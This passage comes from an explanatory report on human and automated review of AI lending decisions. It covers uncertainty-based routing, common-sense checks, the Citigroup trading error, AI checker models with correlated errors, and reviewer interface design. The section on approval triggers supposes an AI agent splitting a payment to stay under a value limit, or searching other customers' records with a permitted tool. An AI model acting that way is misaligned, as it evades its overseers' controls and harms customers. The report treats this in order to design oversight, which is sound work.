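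The method uses past cases to make the sets large enough to include the correct answer at a chosen rate, here 90%. The standard version applies this target to all cases together, so the sets can meet it even if they miss the correct answer much more often for the rare outcome than for the common one. In data on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted, the sets included the correct answer for only 58% of the defaulters. Setting the target separately for each outcome raised that rate to 90%.

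Singh and colleagues then set the cost of a missed default at ten times that of a false alarm, and the cost of a review at half that of a false alarm. On the Taiwanese data, routing reduced the total cost by 13.6% compared with using software alone at the best threshold. They report that routing generally reduced the total cost across the datasets as long as reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time.

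These gains required many reviewers. Across all 15 datasets, the version with separate targets sent 38% of cases to people, and a version that also controlled costs sent 72%. At the illustrative lender, the first version would send 3,830 cases a day to about 64 reviewers, and the second would send 7,190 to about 120. The second version had the lowest average cost in the comparison, 0.021 per case, but that figure can't include a realistic cost for review when so many cases went to a person.

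In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) tested a routing system with two thresholds. The software approves payments with low fraud scores and blocks those with high scores, and analysts review those in between. The software may act alone only if recent random checks provide strong enough evidence that its error rate is below a limit. Deng replayed three sets of past transactions in date order and used their known outcomes as the check results.

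On one day in the online purchase data, the system automatically approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments and sent the other 490 to analysts. Analysts would also have checked 308 of the approved payments at random, bringing their workload to 24% of all payments. Fraud made up 1.5% of the automatic approvals, below the limit of 2%. The system blocked no payments automatically because the evidence did not support it. In two of the three datasets, it never gathered enough evidence for automatic blocking.

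Both studies used historical data, and neither measured how well real people handled the cases, so they are better evidence of how many cases a careful routing rule would refer to reviewers than of how many errors those reviewers would catch.

### Errors the software is sure about

If reviewers see only the cases the software is uncertain about, they can't catch errors in cases where it appears certain. The man with the severance pay has no current income on paper, so his application looks like an easy refusal. The software's uncertainty about it would be far below the threshold for review, and hiring more reviewers would not help him unless that threshold were lowered a lot.

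The problem is worse when the probabilities are *miscalibrated*, meaning that they don't match how often the software is right. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 applications, the software reports a 99.5% chance of being right about each one, so the lender expects ten errors. If the software is actually right 97.5% of the time, there are 50. None of the 50 reaches a reviewer if the lender sends on only applications with a reported chance of error above 1%.

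*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of result. The tests used remote-sensing images, but a lender could apply the idea by sending refusals for human review more readily than approvals. The lender would still need to know which probabilities are unreliable.

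Routing may also affect groups of customers differently. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), credit models' predictions are more likely to be uncertain for applicants from groups with little or biased historical data. These applicants therefore go to manual review more often, wait longer, and depend more on which loan officer they get. Review may help someone with an unusual but sound application, though for someone who needs the money this week, the delay may do as much harm as a refusal.

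### Language models that guess

A language model that drafts a credit proposal doesn't produce a repayment probability that the bank could compare with a threshold. The bank could instead refer a case to a person whenever the draft marks something as unknown. This works only if the model marks unknowns instead of filling them in with guesses.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge in fields that include business and law. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, among those it did not answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a revised set of questions introduced in October, the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon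 at high effort.

The rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a rate of 51% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and never gives partial answers. At a rate of 51%, it answers about ten of the other 20 wrongly and declines the rest. At a rate of 4%, it answers about one wrongly and declines 19. The lender would have almost twice as many questions to refer, but would receive about one wrong answer instead of ten.

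The test measures models' recall, but a credit assistant usually works from documents, so these rates can't predict errors in loan files. A low rate also doesn't show that a model can answer the questions correctly, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of doubt. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) used such signals to route mathematics and medical exam questions. They point out that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can repeat a mistake.

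The system also has to estimate how reliable the signal is, and it gets feedback only on the questions it refers. If it overestimates the model's accuracy at one level of agreement, it stops referring those questions and gets no feedback to correct the error. To prevent this, Saketos and colleagues had their method use a worst-case estimate of the model's accuracy until it had received enough expert answers. A lender that copied this would need extra reviewers in the first weeks.

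### When the economy changes

A threshold that worked last year may fail in a recession. A steady job is a weaker sign that someone will repay when employers are laying people off, but a model trained in better times will still rate applicants with steady jobs as likely to repay. Suppose the lender's daily errors double to 200, and all 100 new ones are in cases the software scores as safe. Reviewers still see 40 errors and catch 28, so their results look the same, but the number of errors they never see rises from 60 to 160.

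Deng proves that past outcomes alone cannot guarantee that current decisions are safe. Two payment firms could have identical records up to this morning, while all of today's automatic approvals are sound at one and fraudulent at the other. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how fast risk can change.

Cautious assumptions about how risk changes can sharply reduce automation. In the data on online purchases, the system approved 84% of payments automatically when Deng assumed that the fraud rate among these payments would not change. When he allowed for it to rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, the system approved only 5% automatically, and with twice that allowance it approved none. But optimistic assumptions are dangerous when risk does rise. In simulations of this case, assuming no change allowed unsafe automation in up to 99.96% of trials, compared with about 4% when the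 assumed rate was correct.

Lenders have a harder problem than payment firms because loan defaults can take months to appear. If a lender's evidence were 90 days old, an allowance of 0.05 percentage points a day would add up to 4.5 points, more than twice the 2% limit in Deng's test. Credit risk usually changes more slowly than fraud, so the allowance could be smaller, but the lender would have to justify that choice without knowing what will happen over the next few months.

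### When people learn the threshold

If every loan above $50,000 goes to a reviewer, a fraudster who knows this will ask for $49,000. Honest customers may do the same to get a faster answer. Staff are even better placed to avoid review because they see which applications go through. At the American car lender described earlier, the underwriters' riskiest borrowers had loans clustered just below the limit of 125% of the car's value.

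Lenders can make a limit harder to exploit by adding up a customer's applications over several months, combining several signals, or sending a random sample of cases below the limit for review. They can also keep the limit secret, but then front-desk staff can't tell a customer why an application is taking longer, and the staff may still work out the limit after a few hundred cases.

### When reviewers get too many cases

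The illustrative lender can refer at most 6% of its evaluations to reviewers, and somewhat less if it wants spare capacity for busy days. In Deng's tests, analysts had to review between 24% and 46% of transactions on average. The 46% average came from data on European card payments, where analysts had to review every payment in at least one in 20 of the simulated hours.

Saketos and colleagues raise the threshold for review as the queue grows, so the system refers fewer cases. Their rule refers a case only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of making later cases wait. When experts were slow, this method did better than one that ignored the queue. However, it assumes that experts are always right, and at a lender, two customers with identical applications could be treated differently because one applied on a busier day.

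Overloaded reviewers also make more mistakes, but most routing methods treat their accuracy as constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) presents a system that tracks each expert's recent results and refers fewer cases to them when their accuracy drops. It outperformed earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech. A lender would have trouble using it for loans, because a reviewer's accuracy will have recovered long before a default reveals the mistake.

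### Approval triggers for AI agents

An AI agent that makes payments or signs contracts needs different routing, because one task may involve many actions and most of them are harmless. An *approval trigger* is a rule that stops the agent before a particular action. The agent proposes the action, and a separate program compares it with the rules. If a rule applies, the program holds the action and shows it to a person, who approves or refuses it. The program must be outside the agent's control, since an agent that misunderstands its task may also misjudge whether it needs permission. The approval should cover only the exact action shown, so the agent cannot change the payee afterwards.

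A value limit is the easiest review trigger to write. For example, a lender might let an agent pay up to $1,000 without approval. But the agent could then pay a $5,000 invoice in five parts, perhaps only because larger payments had failed. The lender therefore also needs a limit on the total for each payee and each day. For the largest payments, the Financial Stability Board suggests requiring two people to approve, or keeping the agent out of the payment system so that a person has to send the money.

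Irreversible actions may need approval whatever their value. An instant payment to the wrong account can be harder to recover than a much larger transfer that the bank can still cancel. Binding loan offers and the deletion of customer records may need approval for the same reason. The lender can make some of these actions reversible by delaying them. If it holds payments for an hour, a reviewer has time to stop a bad one without having to approve every payment.

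A third trigger stops the agent when it acts outside its assigned task. If its task is to collect an applicant's payslips, it has no reason to change the applicant's address. The lender can enforce this with a list of permitted tools, accounts and payees. It is harder to catch an agent that uses a permitted tool for the wrong purpose, such as looking up other customers in a database it is allowed to search. To do so, the lender needs a record of what the agent looked at and a rule about how much data the task should require.

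Triggers also have to fit the number of reviewers. At the illustrative lender, a rule that required approval for one step in each application would produce 10,000 requests a day, and the ten reviewers could handle 600 at most. The lender would have to require approval only for unusually large payments and a few irreversible actions, and rely on fixed limits to block other actions the agent should not take.

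## Common-sense checks on inputs and results

Routing by uncertainty misses errors that the software makes with high confidence. A *common-sense check* can catch some of them because it does not depend on that confidence. A person or a fixed rule applies a simple test of whether an input or a result is plausible. For example, an application that lists 40 years in one job for a 35-year-old must contain an error. Anyone can see this without knowing how the lender's model works, and the test stays the same if the lender replaces the model.

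A computer can run a fixed rule on all 10,000 of the illustrative lender's daily evaluations, so people review only the cases it flags. But an evaluation that passes may still be wrong, because many wrong figures are plausible.

### What the checks compare

The simplest checks give each field a range, a format and a unit. If a form asks for an interest rate in per cent and someone enters 5.5% as 550 basis points, an upper limit of 100 will catch the error. American lenders must report mortgage data to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose *2025 FIG (Filing Instructions Guide)* lists what each field may contain. The loan type, for example, must be one of four codes. Lenders must run many such checks and deal with every problem before they can file.

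Other checks test whether totals agree. If an applicant lists monthly debt payments of $200, $350 and $450, the total must be $1,000. If the stated total is $1,400, there is an error, but the check doesn't show which figure is wrong. The mortgage filing also has to state how many entries it contains, so counting them can reveal missing ones.

Comparing inputs with a source document catches figures that are plausible but wrong, such as an income of $5,400 when the payslip shows $4,500. This takes more work than checking plausibility alone, because a person or a program has to find and read the document. It fails if the document is forged or out of date.

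A lender can also look for large changes since the last evaluation. If a customer's estimated risk of default jumps from 2% to 30% in a month without a missed payment, the customer may have lost a job, or a data feed may have failed. This check catches sudden faults well but misses any that were there from the start.

Some checks test the model's behaviour. For example, a higher income should not lower a credit score if all else is equal. To test this, the lender copies an application, raises the income from $4,000 to $4,400 a month and scores both versions. If the score falls, the model has a fault. A relationship that only goes in one direction is called *monotonic*, and developers can build it into a model during training.

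Without such a rule, models can learn patterns that defy common sense. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) describes a model that rated people five or six months behind on their bills as less likely to default than people two or three months behind. It had copied the averages in its training data. Adding the rule removed the problem and barely changed the model's accuracy.

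One rule may not be enough to keep a model's results sensible. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) gives the example of a model that never improved a customer's score for an additional late payment. But a customer with a payment 30 to 59 days late could still improve their score by waiting until it was 60 to 89 days late. To prevent this, the developers needed another rule that compared the two kinds of lateness.

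Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, used five public credit datasets to measure how these rules affect a model's ability to rank people who default as riskier than people who repay. On large datasets, the rules typically worsened the ranking measure by less than 0.2%. The loss was around 2–3% on smaller datasets where the rules covered many inputs. A large lender therefore has little reason to go without them. But the rules do not make a model fair. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out that a model can obey every such rule and still make more errors about some groups than others.

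Finally, a lender can compare its model's results with those of a much simpler one, such as a rule that rejects any loan whose payments exceed 40% of income. If the rule rejects a loan that the main model rates as very safe, a reviewer should find out why. Some differences are expected, since the lender would not need the complicated model if the results always matched, so reviewers should investigate only large ones.

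### An annual income in the monthly field

For example, an applicant who earns $48,000 a year might enter that figure in a box for monthly income. The software would then record an income of $576,000 a year and might approve a five-year loan of $150,000 at 10% interest, with payments of about $3,187 a month. Those payments are less than 7% of the recorded income, but 80% of the $4,000 a month the applicant really earns before tax.

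| Check (illustrative) | What it finds | Catches the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income must be below $100,000 | $48,000 is within the range | No |
| Warning when monthly income exceeds $25,000 | $48,000 is above the limit | Yes, but it also flags people who do earn that much |
| Annual income must equal 12 times monthly income | A mismatch, if the applicant entered both figures | Only if the software did not calculate one from the other |
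| Comparison with a payslip | The payslip shows $4,000 | Yes |
| Change since the last application | Income was $3,900 a year ago | Yes, but only for existing customers |
| Higher income must not lower the score | The score rises with income | No |
| Simple formula using the same income field | Payments look easily affordable | No |
| Simple formula using deposits in the bank account | Payments look unaffordable | Yes |

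If a loan applicant's income is wrongly recorded as $48,000 a month, testing the model's behaviour won't reveal the error, because the model is working properly and someone with that income could afford the loan. A simple formula that uses the same figure will also approve the loan, however different its calculations are. Most of the checks that catch the error rely on separate information, such as a payslip or the customer's bank deposits.

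The easiest fix may be to have the form display "You earn $576,000 a year. Is this correct?" Most applicants would then notice the mistake before the lender had to look for it.

### Warnings and hard stops

When a check finds a problem, the system can issue a *warning*, which a person can dismiss, or a *hard stop*, which that person cannot override. A negative income should trigger a hard stop because it is impossible. An income of $30,000 a month should trigger only a warning, because some people earn that much.

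A hard stop blocks a case even when no one is paying attention, while a warning works only if someone reads it and takes it seriously. But someone must choose a sensible limit for the hard stop beforehand. If the limit is too low, the lender turns away real customers. One compromise is to let a second person with more authority release a blocked case after looking at the evidence.

False alarms also add up across warning rules, even when each rule looks reasonable by itself. Suppose the illustrative lender has ten rules, each of which flags 0.5% of correct evaluations. If the rules flag cases independently, together they will flag about 480 correct evaluations a day. The ten reviewers can examine only 600 cases, so they would spend most of their time on false alarms.

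### Citigroup's trading error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer dismissed hundreds of warnings and accidentally began selling a huge basket of shares. The system was ordinary trading software, not AI. In May 2024, two British regulators fined the firm a total of about £62 million. They were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

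According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly and typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order for 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,700. The resulting basket contained 349 stocks and was worth $444 billion.

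The trader checked the total, but a price feed had failed and the software had replaced the missing price with −1. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

The software then displayed 711 warning messages in one pop-up window. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss the rest without reading them. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 of the messages were hard stops, which blocked orders worth $248 billion. The trader overrode all the other warnings. One of them concerned the total value of the basket but gave no figure because of the failed feed, and read only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". A final window did show the remaining total of about $196 billion, more than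 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

Controls later in the process suspended many of the orders, but the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest after about 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

A hard stop on the total value of a basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion at the time of the error, but the firm had never introduced one in London. The FCA also concluded that a hard stop based on each stock's normal trading volume would have cancelled every order. London already had that control for orders sent to the market by a different route.

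Citigroup added both controls within two weeks. But a $4 billion limit would not stop someone from selling $3 billion of shares instead of $58 million, so the firm also cut the limit for each stock in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. Hard stops like these cap the damage from a mistake, but someone still has to notice a warning to catch smaller mistakes.

Having more people watch did not help much either. One team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. A second team's monitoring system had filtered out most of the alerts, and the team's email about the problem arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

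### Does the result fit the customer?

The trader eventually found the mistake by looking at a separate risk system. The trader expected the desk to have a position of just over $1 billion that would gain if share prices rose. Instead, the system showed an $800 million position that would gain if prices fell, and it was growing quickly.

A loan reviewer can do the same by asking whether a result fits what the lender knows about the customer. If the applicant with the misplaced income is a school caretaker, an income of $576,000 a year makes no sense. The reviewer can catch this mistake even if nobody foresaw it and wrote a rule for it. But the reviewer needs a rough idea of the right answer before looking, and must base it on information the original error hasn't affected. The trader's first check failed because it relied on the number on the screen, which was wrong.

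Reviewers can mistake prejudice for common sense, which is a serious danger. A reviewer may doubt that a young immigrant earns $12,000 a month but accept the same figure from an older applicant with a familiar surname. According to the researcher quoted earlier, one German bank refused good applications because of a bad "gut feeling". That feeling might have come from experience or bias, and the bank could not have told which.

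One safeguard is to require reviewers who object to an application to name a fact that they can check. For example, a reviewer who thinks an income looks too high for a caretaker can ask for a payslip, and must drop the objection if the payslip confirms the income. A feeling that something about the customer seems wrong gives the reviewer nothing to check and should not be enough to refuse a loan. Bias can still affect whom reviewers ask for a payslip, so the lender also needs a rule that treats everyone with the same figures the same way.

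Common-sense checks also fail on cases that are correct but unusual. A farmer may receive most of a year's income after the harvest, and an author may get one large payment every few years. A check for sudden changes will flag both. The flag should prompt a question to the customer rather than an automatic refusal, which would penalize people for unusual circumstances.

The severance couple's refusal, by contrast, looks normal because the decisive fact is missing from the file. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and AI models spot flaws in a chain of reasoning, and both found omissions the hardest to detect. Unlike a contradiction or an invented fact, an omission leaves nothing in the text to point to, so the reader has to think of what should be there.

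### Using a second AI model as the checker

A second AI model can read a whole file in seconds and look for problems that no fixed rule covers. The Financial Stability Board's draft accepts AI monitoring as a supplement to human oversight, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

Suppose a lender uses a second model to check the first. If the first model makes 100 errors and the checker catches 90% of them, 10 remain. But the lender may have measured that 90% rate on errors in general, and the first model's errors are not a random sample of those. If the two models learned from similar data, they will often get the same cases wrong. If the checker misses half of the first model's errors, 50 remain.

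Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this overlap. Two models judge the same set of false claims, such as "this applicant can afford the loan" about people who can't. If the first model wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of the claims and the second a share *p*₂, the share that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] × √[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

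Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the models' errors, which is zero when the errors are independent and rises as they coincide more often. For example, if each model wrongly accepts 10% of 1,000 unaffordable loans, the first makes 100 errors.

| Correlation between errors | First model's errors that the checker misses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.28 | 35 |
| 0.44 | 50 |

The middle row uses a correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured by testing 15 models with downloadable weights on five collections of true and false statements. They read the models' judgments from their answers and from their internal activity. The average correlation was 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for one way of reading the activity. When they compared these internal readings, disagreement between two models exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate model's errors.

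In these tests, pairing models from different developers, as a lender might do to solve this problem, helped surprisingly little. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. This is because the overlap in the formula also depends on how often each model is wrong, so an accurate checker can be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different developer.

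These models had to judge short statements without reasoning first. A current model that works through a loan file step by step may do better, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that the errors were far from independent.

### How often models make the same mistake

Other studies also find a lot of overlap in models' mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of errors that a checker would miss.

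Adding more models does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but wrong answers won the vote too often.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how much independent information a panel of models provides. The formula divides the number of models by 1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation. The paper's panel of nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so it was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

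Kohli's task was to judge how two sentences relate to each other, and the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' errors were probably reasonable readings. There is less room for reasonable disagreement when a lender asks whether a payslip shows $4,000.

Newer models' errors may overlap less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check whether other AI systems' work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming tasks, which is encouraging but well short of independence. If the overlap is the number of shared errors divided by the number of distinct errors the two models made, two models that each make 100 errors share about 28 to 35 of them.

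Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether review by a second model catches more errors by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's model did about as well, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than the original model checking its own work.

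A lender can't infer its own checker's detection rate from any of these studies, so it has to test the checker on errors that its first model makes. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends checking AI judges in finance against human-rated cases, because two models can agree for the wrong reasons.

### What the checker should see

A checker that reads only the first model's summary may repeat that model's conclusion. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents each handled one step and filed a report. Arslan planted a fault at one step and asked another AI model to find it. When none of the agents had suspected the faulty step, the auditing model identified it from their reports in 4.1% of cases, which is worse than guessing. When given the original documents for the same cases, it identified the step 60.3% of the time.

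Arslan then removed from the reports only the line naming the step that the agent suspected. Accuracy in these cases rose from 4.1% to 45.2%, but when the agents had suspected the right step, it fell from 70.5% to 55.7%. Hiding the first model's conclusion therefore helps most when that conclusion is often wrong. At a lender whose software is right 99% of the time, the extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit, although hiding the conclusion had no clear downside in a second simulation, of software development. Giving the checker the payslips and bank statements is a safer measure than hiding the conclusion.

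A lender can also limit what the checker may do. In *FinReporting* (2026), a system that extracts figures from company accounts, the checking model can only keep a figure, repair it or send it to a person. It may repair a figure only if the original was missing or unreadable and the filing clearly supports the new one. This matters because models may be better at leaving correct figures alone than at fixing wrong ones. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that leading models rarely raised false alarms about correct tables, but often failed to identify the wrong entry or correct it.

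Asking models about both a claim and its opposite can expose some shared errors. If two models each accept both "the income covers the payments" and "the income does not cover the payments", both have made a mistake, and a person can see this without knowing the right answer. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims both models accepted, depending on the dataset. The rest went undetected because both models gave wrong answers that were consistent across the two versions.

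### Fixed rules that an AI model writes

Some financial rules are too varied for staff to program by hand but precise enough for a computer to apply. Examples include *covenants*, the conditions a borrower must meet under a business loan, which are worded differently in every agreement. A covenant may require that the borrower's debt not exceed three times its annual earnings. A borrower with $24 million of debt and $10 million of annual earnings has a ratio of 2.4, so its earnings can fall by 20%, to $8 million, before it breaks the rule.

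In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) trained small AI models to translate each loan covenant into a formula once. A conventional program, rather than an AI model, then applies the formula to the borrower's figures every quarter. This helps because models that read the covenant and answered directly were often least accurate when the borrower had just broken the limit. One large model answered 94.6% of questions correctly when the borrower was comfortably within the limit, but only 52.2% when the borrower had just broken it.

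Hall and Eiers used the formulas to check seven other models' answers. The formulas caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 5% of correct answers. That would be too many false alarms for the illustrative lender, about 495 a day from its 9,900 correct evaluations. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.8% or less when they used only formulas on which two separately trained translators agreed.

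Shared mistakes were also a problem here. Two translators that began from the same partly trained model agreed on 132 of 143 covenants, but 19 of those formulas were wrong in some circumstances, most of them only on dates at or before the day a limit took effect. Translators from different model families agreed less often, on 78–79% of covenants, but when they agreed, the answers were right at least 99.9% of the time. Mixing model families worked much better here than Gorbett and colleagues found, possibly because two translators are unlikely to produce the same wrong formula, whereas two models answering true or false can easily make the same mistake.

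The test used real covenants but invented financial figures. Hall and Eiers also kept only covenants that two other AI models had interpreted identically, which favours simple ones. Their main translator's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 88.8% on covenants with changing dates or special conditions. A lender would still need an analyst to read the covenants on which the translators disagree, which is about one in five if the translators come from different model families. But the analyst would need to settle each covenant's meaning only once, and the program could then check the covenant every quarter for the life of the loan.

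## Presenting a case so that the reviewer forms a judgment

A reviewer who receives the right cases may still approve whatever the software recommends. What the screen shows first, and in what form, affects whether reviewers form their own view. Changing the screen is cheap compared with hiring reviewers, although some changes make each review slower.

### Three ways to order a review

Most commonly, the reviewer sees the recommendation first and then confirms or changes it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RisCanvi, which officials in Catalonia use to assess whether prison inmates will reoffend. It shows a risk level, with one button to accept it and another to modify it. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The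 3.2% covers all risk levels, so the figures don't show how many of the accepted ratings were wrong.

Showing the AI's recommendation before the case file risks *anchoring*, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust too little. A reviewer who sees "refuse" first may read the file mainly for reasons to refuse.

A second option is to have the reviewer read the file and record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. The reviewer can then change the decision. In a looser version, the reviewer sees the evidence first and can click a button to see the recommendation without recording a decision beforehand.

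Agudo and colleagues compared the first two orders in two experiments. In one, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged the guilt of three defendants. A supposed AI system assessed the first two defendants correctly and the third wrongly. Across the experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgment. The participants were not legal professionals, and a system that is wrong in one of three cases is much worse than most lending software.

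### What a first judgment costs in time

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured both the benefit and the delay. Online participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants worked with a countdown on the screen. The table shows the average time per puzzle and how often people followed a wrong or second-best recommendation.

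| Experiment | Recommendation first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| 159 people, no timer | 48 seconds, 51% followed | 65 seconds, 37% followed |
| 159 people, timer | 39 seconds, 56% followed | 56 seconds, 42% followed |
| 316 people, no timer | 76 seconds, 41% followed | 79 seconds, 36% followed |
| 316 people, timer | 41 seconds, 59% followed | 55 seconds, 44% followed |

Judging first took 3 to 17 seconds longer. It reduced bad reliance in all four rows, but Swaroop and colleagues report a statistically significant difference only for the larger experiment with a timer. Overall accuracy hardly changed, perhaps partly because people who have worked out an answer pay less attention to good advice as well as bad.

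The effect of judging first also varied between people. In an exploratory analysis of participants under time pressure, those who tended to follow bad advice scored 70% on hard puzzles when they judged first and 55% when they saw the recommendation first. The others did about equally well either way, so for them the extra step mostly added time.

The illustrative lender could make up for the delay if its reviewers caught a slightly larger share of errors. If recording a judgment adds 15 seconds to a six-minute review, the ten reviewers can examine 576 cases a day instead of 600. If the 24 dropped cases contain errors at the same rate as the rest, the reviewers would see about 38 errors instead of 40, and would have to catch 73% of them instead of 70% to catch as many as before. The lender would normally drop its least risky cases, so the improvement needed would be smaller.

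None of these experiments let reviewers request the recommendation, so how much time this takes is less certain. Reviewers who never click to see the recommendation save the time it takes to read it, while those who click immediately still see it before forming a judgment.

### Making people think before they accept advice

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step that interrupts a quick, automatic decision and makes the person think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Asking reviewers for their own judgment first is one form, and hiding the AI's recommendation until they ask for it is a milder one.

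Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested both in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others gave their own answer first, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear.

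When the AI was wrong, people in the three forcing groups found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% for people with no AI. So forcing undid less than half of the damage from bad advice. The three methods did not differ significantly, which is encouraging for the recommendation on request, the least intrusive of them.

Across all the questions, forcing made no difference. People identified the ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse with it when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. Both of these figures are estimates from rounded averages.

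That loss matters more when the software is usually right. Of the 600 cases that the illustrative lender routes to reviewers, the software is wrong about 40 and right about 560. If forcing had the same effects there, reviewers would catch about eight more errors but wrongly change about 28 more correct evaluations. Forcing would be worthwhile only if a missed error did almost four times as much harm as a wrong change. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a reviewer who disagrees with the software can go back to the documents, while the participants had only a picture of a meal. But the calculation is still a good reason to use forcing only on risky cases.

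Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three different forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective forcing steps frustrating or cumbersome. A reviewer who has to complete such a step 60 times a day is likely to look for a way around it.

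### Replacing a precise score with a category

The form of a recommendation matters as well as its timing. Many models give a precise score, such as a 63% chance that an applicant will repay. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) argue that people may decide better if they see only whether the score is above or below a well-chosen threshold.

A category contains less information than a score, so if reviewers combined the score perfectly with what they had read, the exact score would always be at least as good. But many reviewers give the software too little weight. Suppose five applicants have repayment chances of 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, and the lender should approve anyone above 50%. A reviewer who trusts their doubts about all five too much might approve only scores of at least 70%, wrongly refusing the applicants at 55% and 65%.

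Now suppose the screen shows only "above 50%" for each of the five applicants. Their average chance is 75%, which is high enough for the reviewer to approve them all. The message is true, but the strong applicants raise the average enough to get the weak ones approved too. The method can also backfire if the reviewer requires 80%, because that reviewer would have approved two of the five with exact scores but will now refuse them all.

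The threshold comes from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Approving an applicant makes sense when:

chance of repayment × gain if repaid > chance of default × loss if not

The two sides are equal when the chance of repayment is:

threshold = loss if not repaid / (gain if repaid + loss if not repaid)

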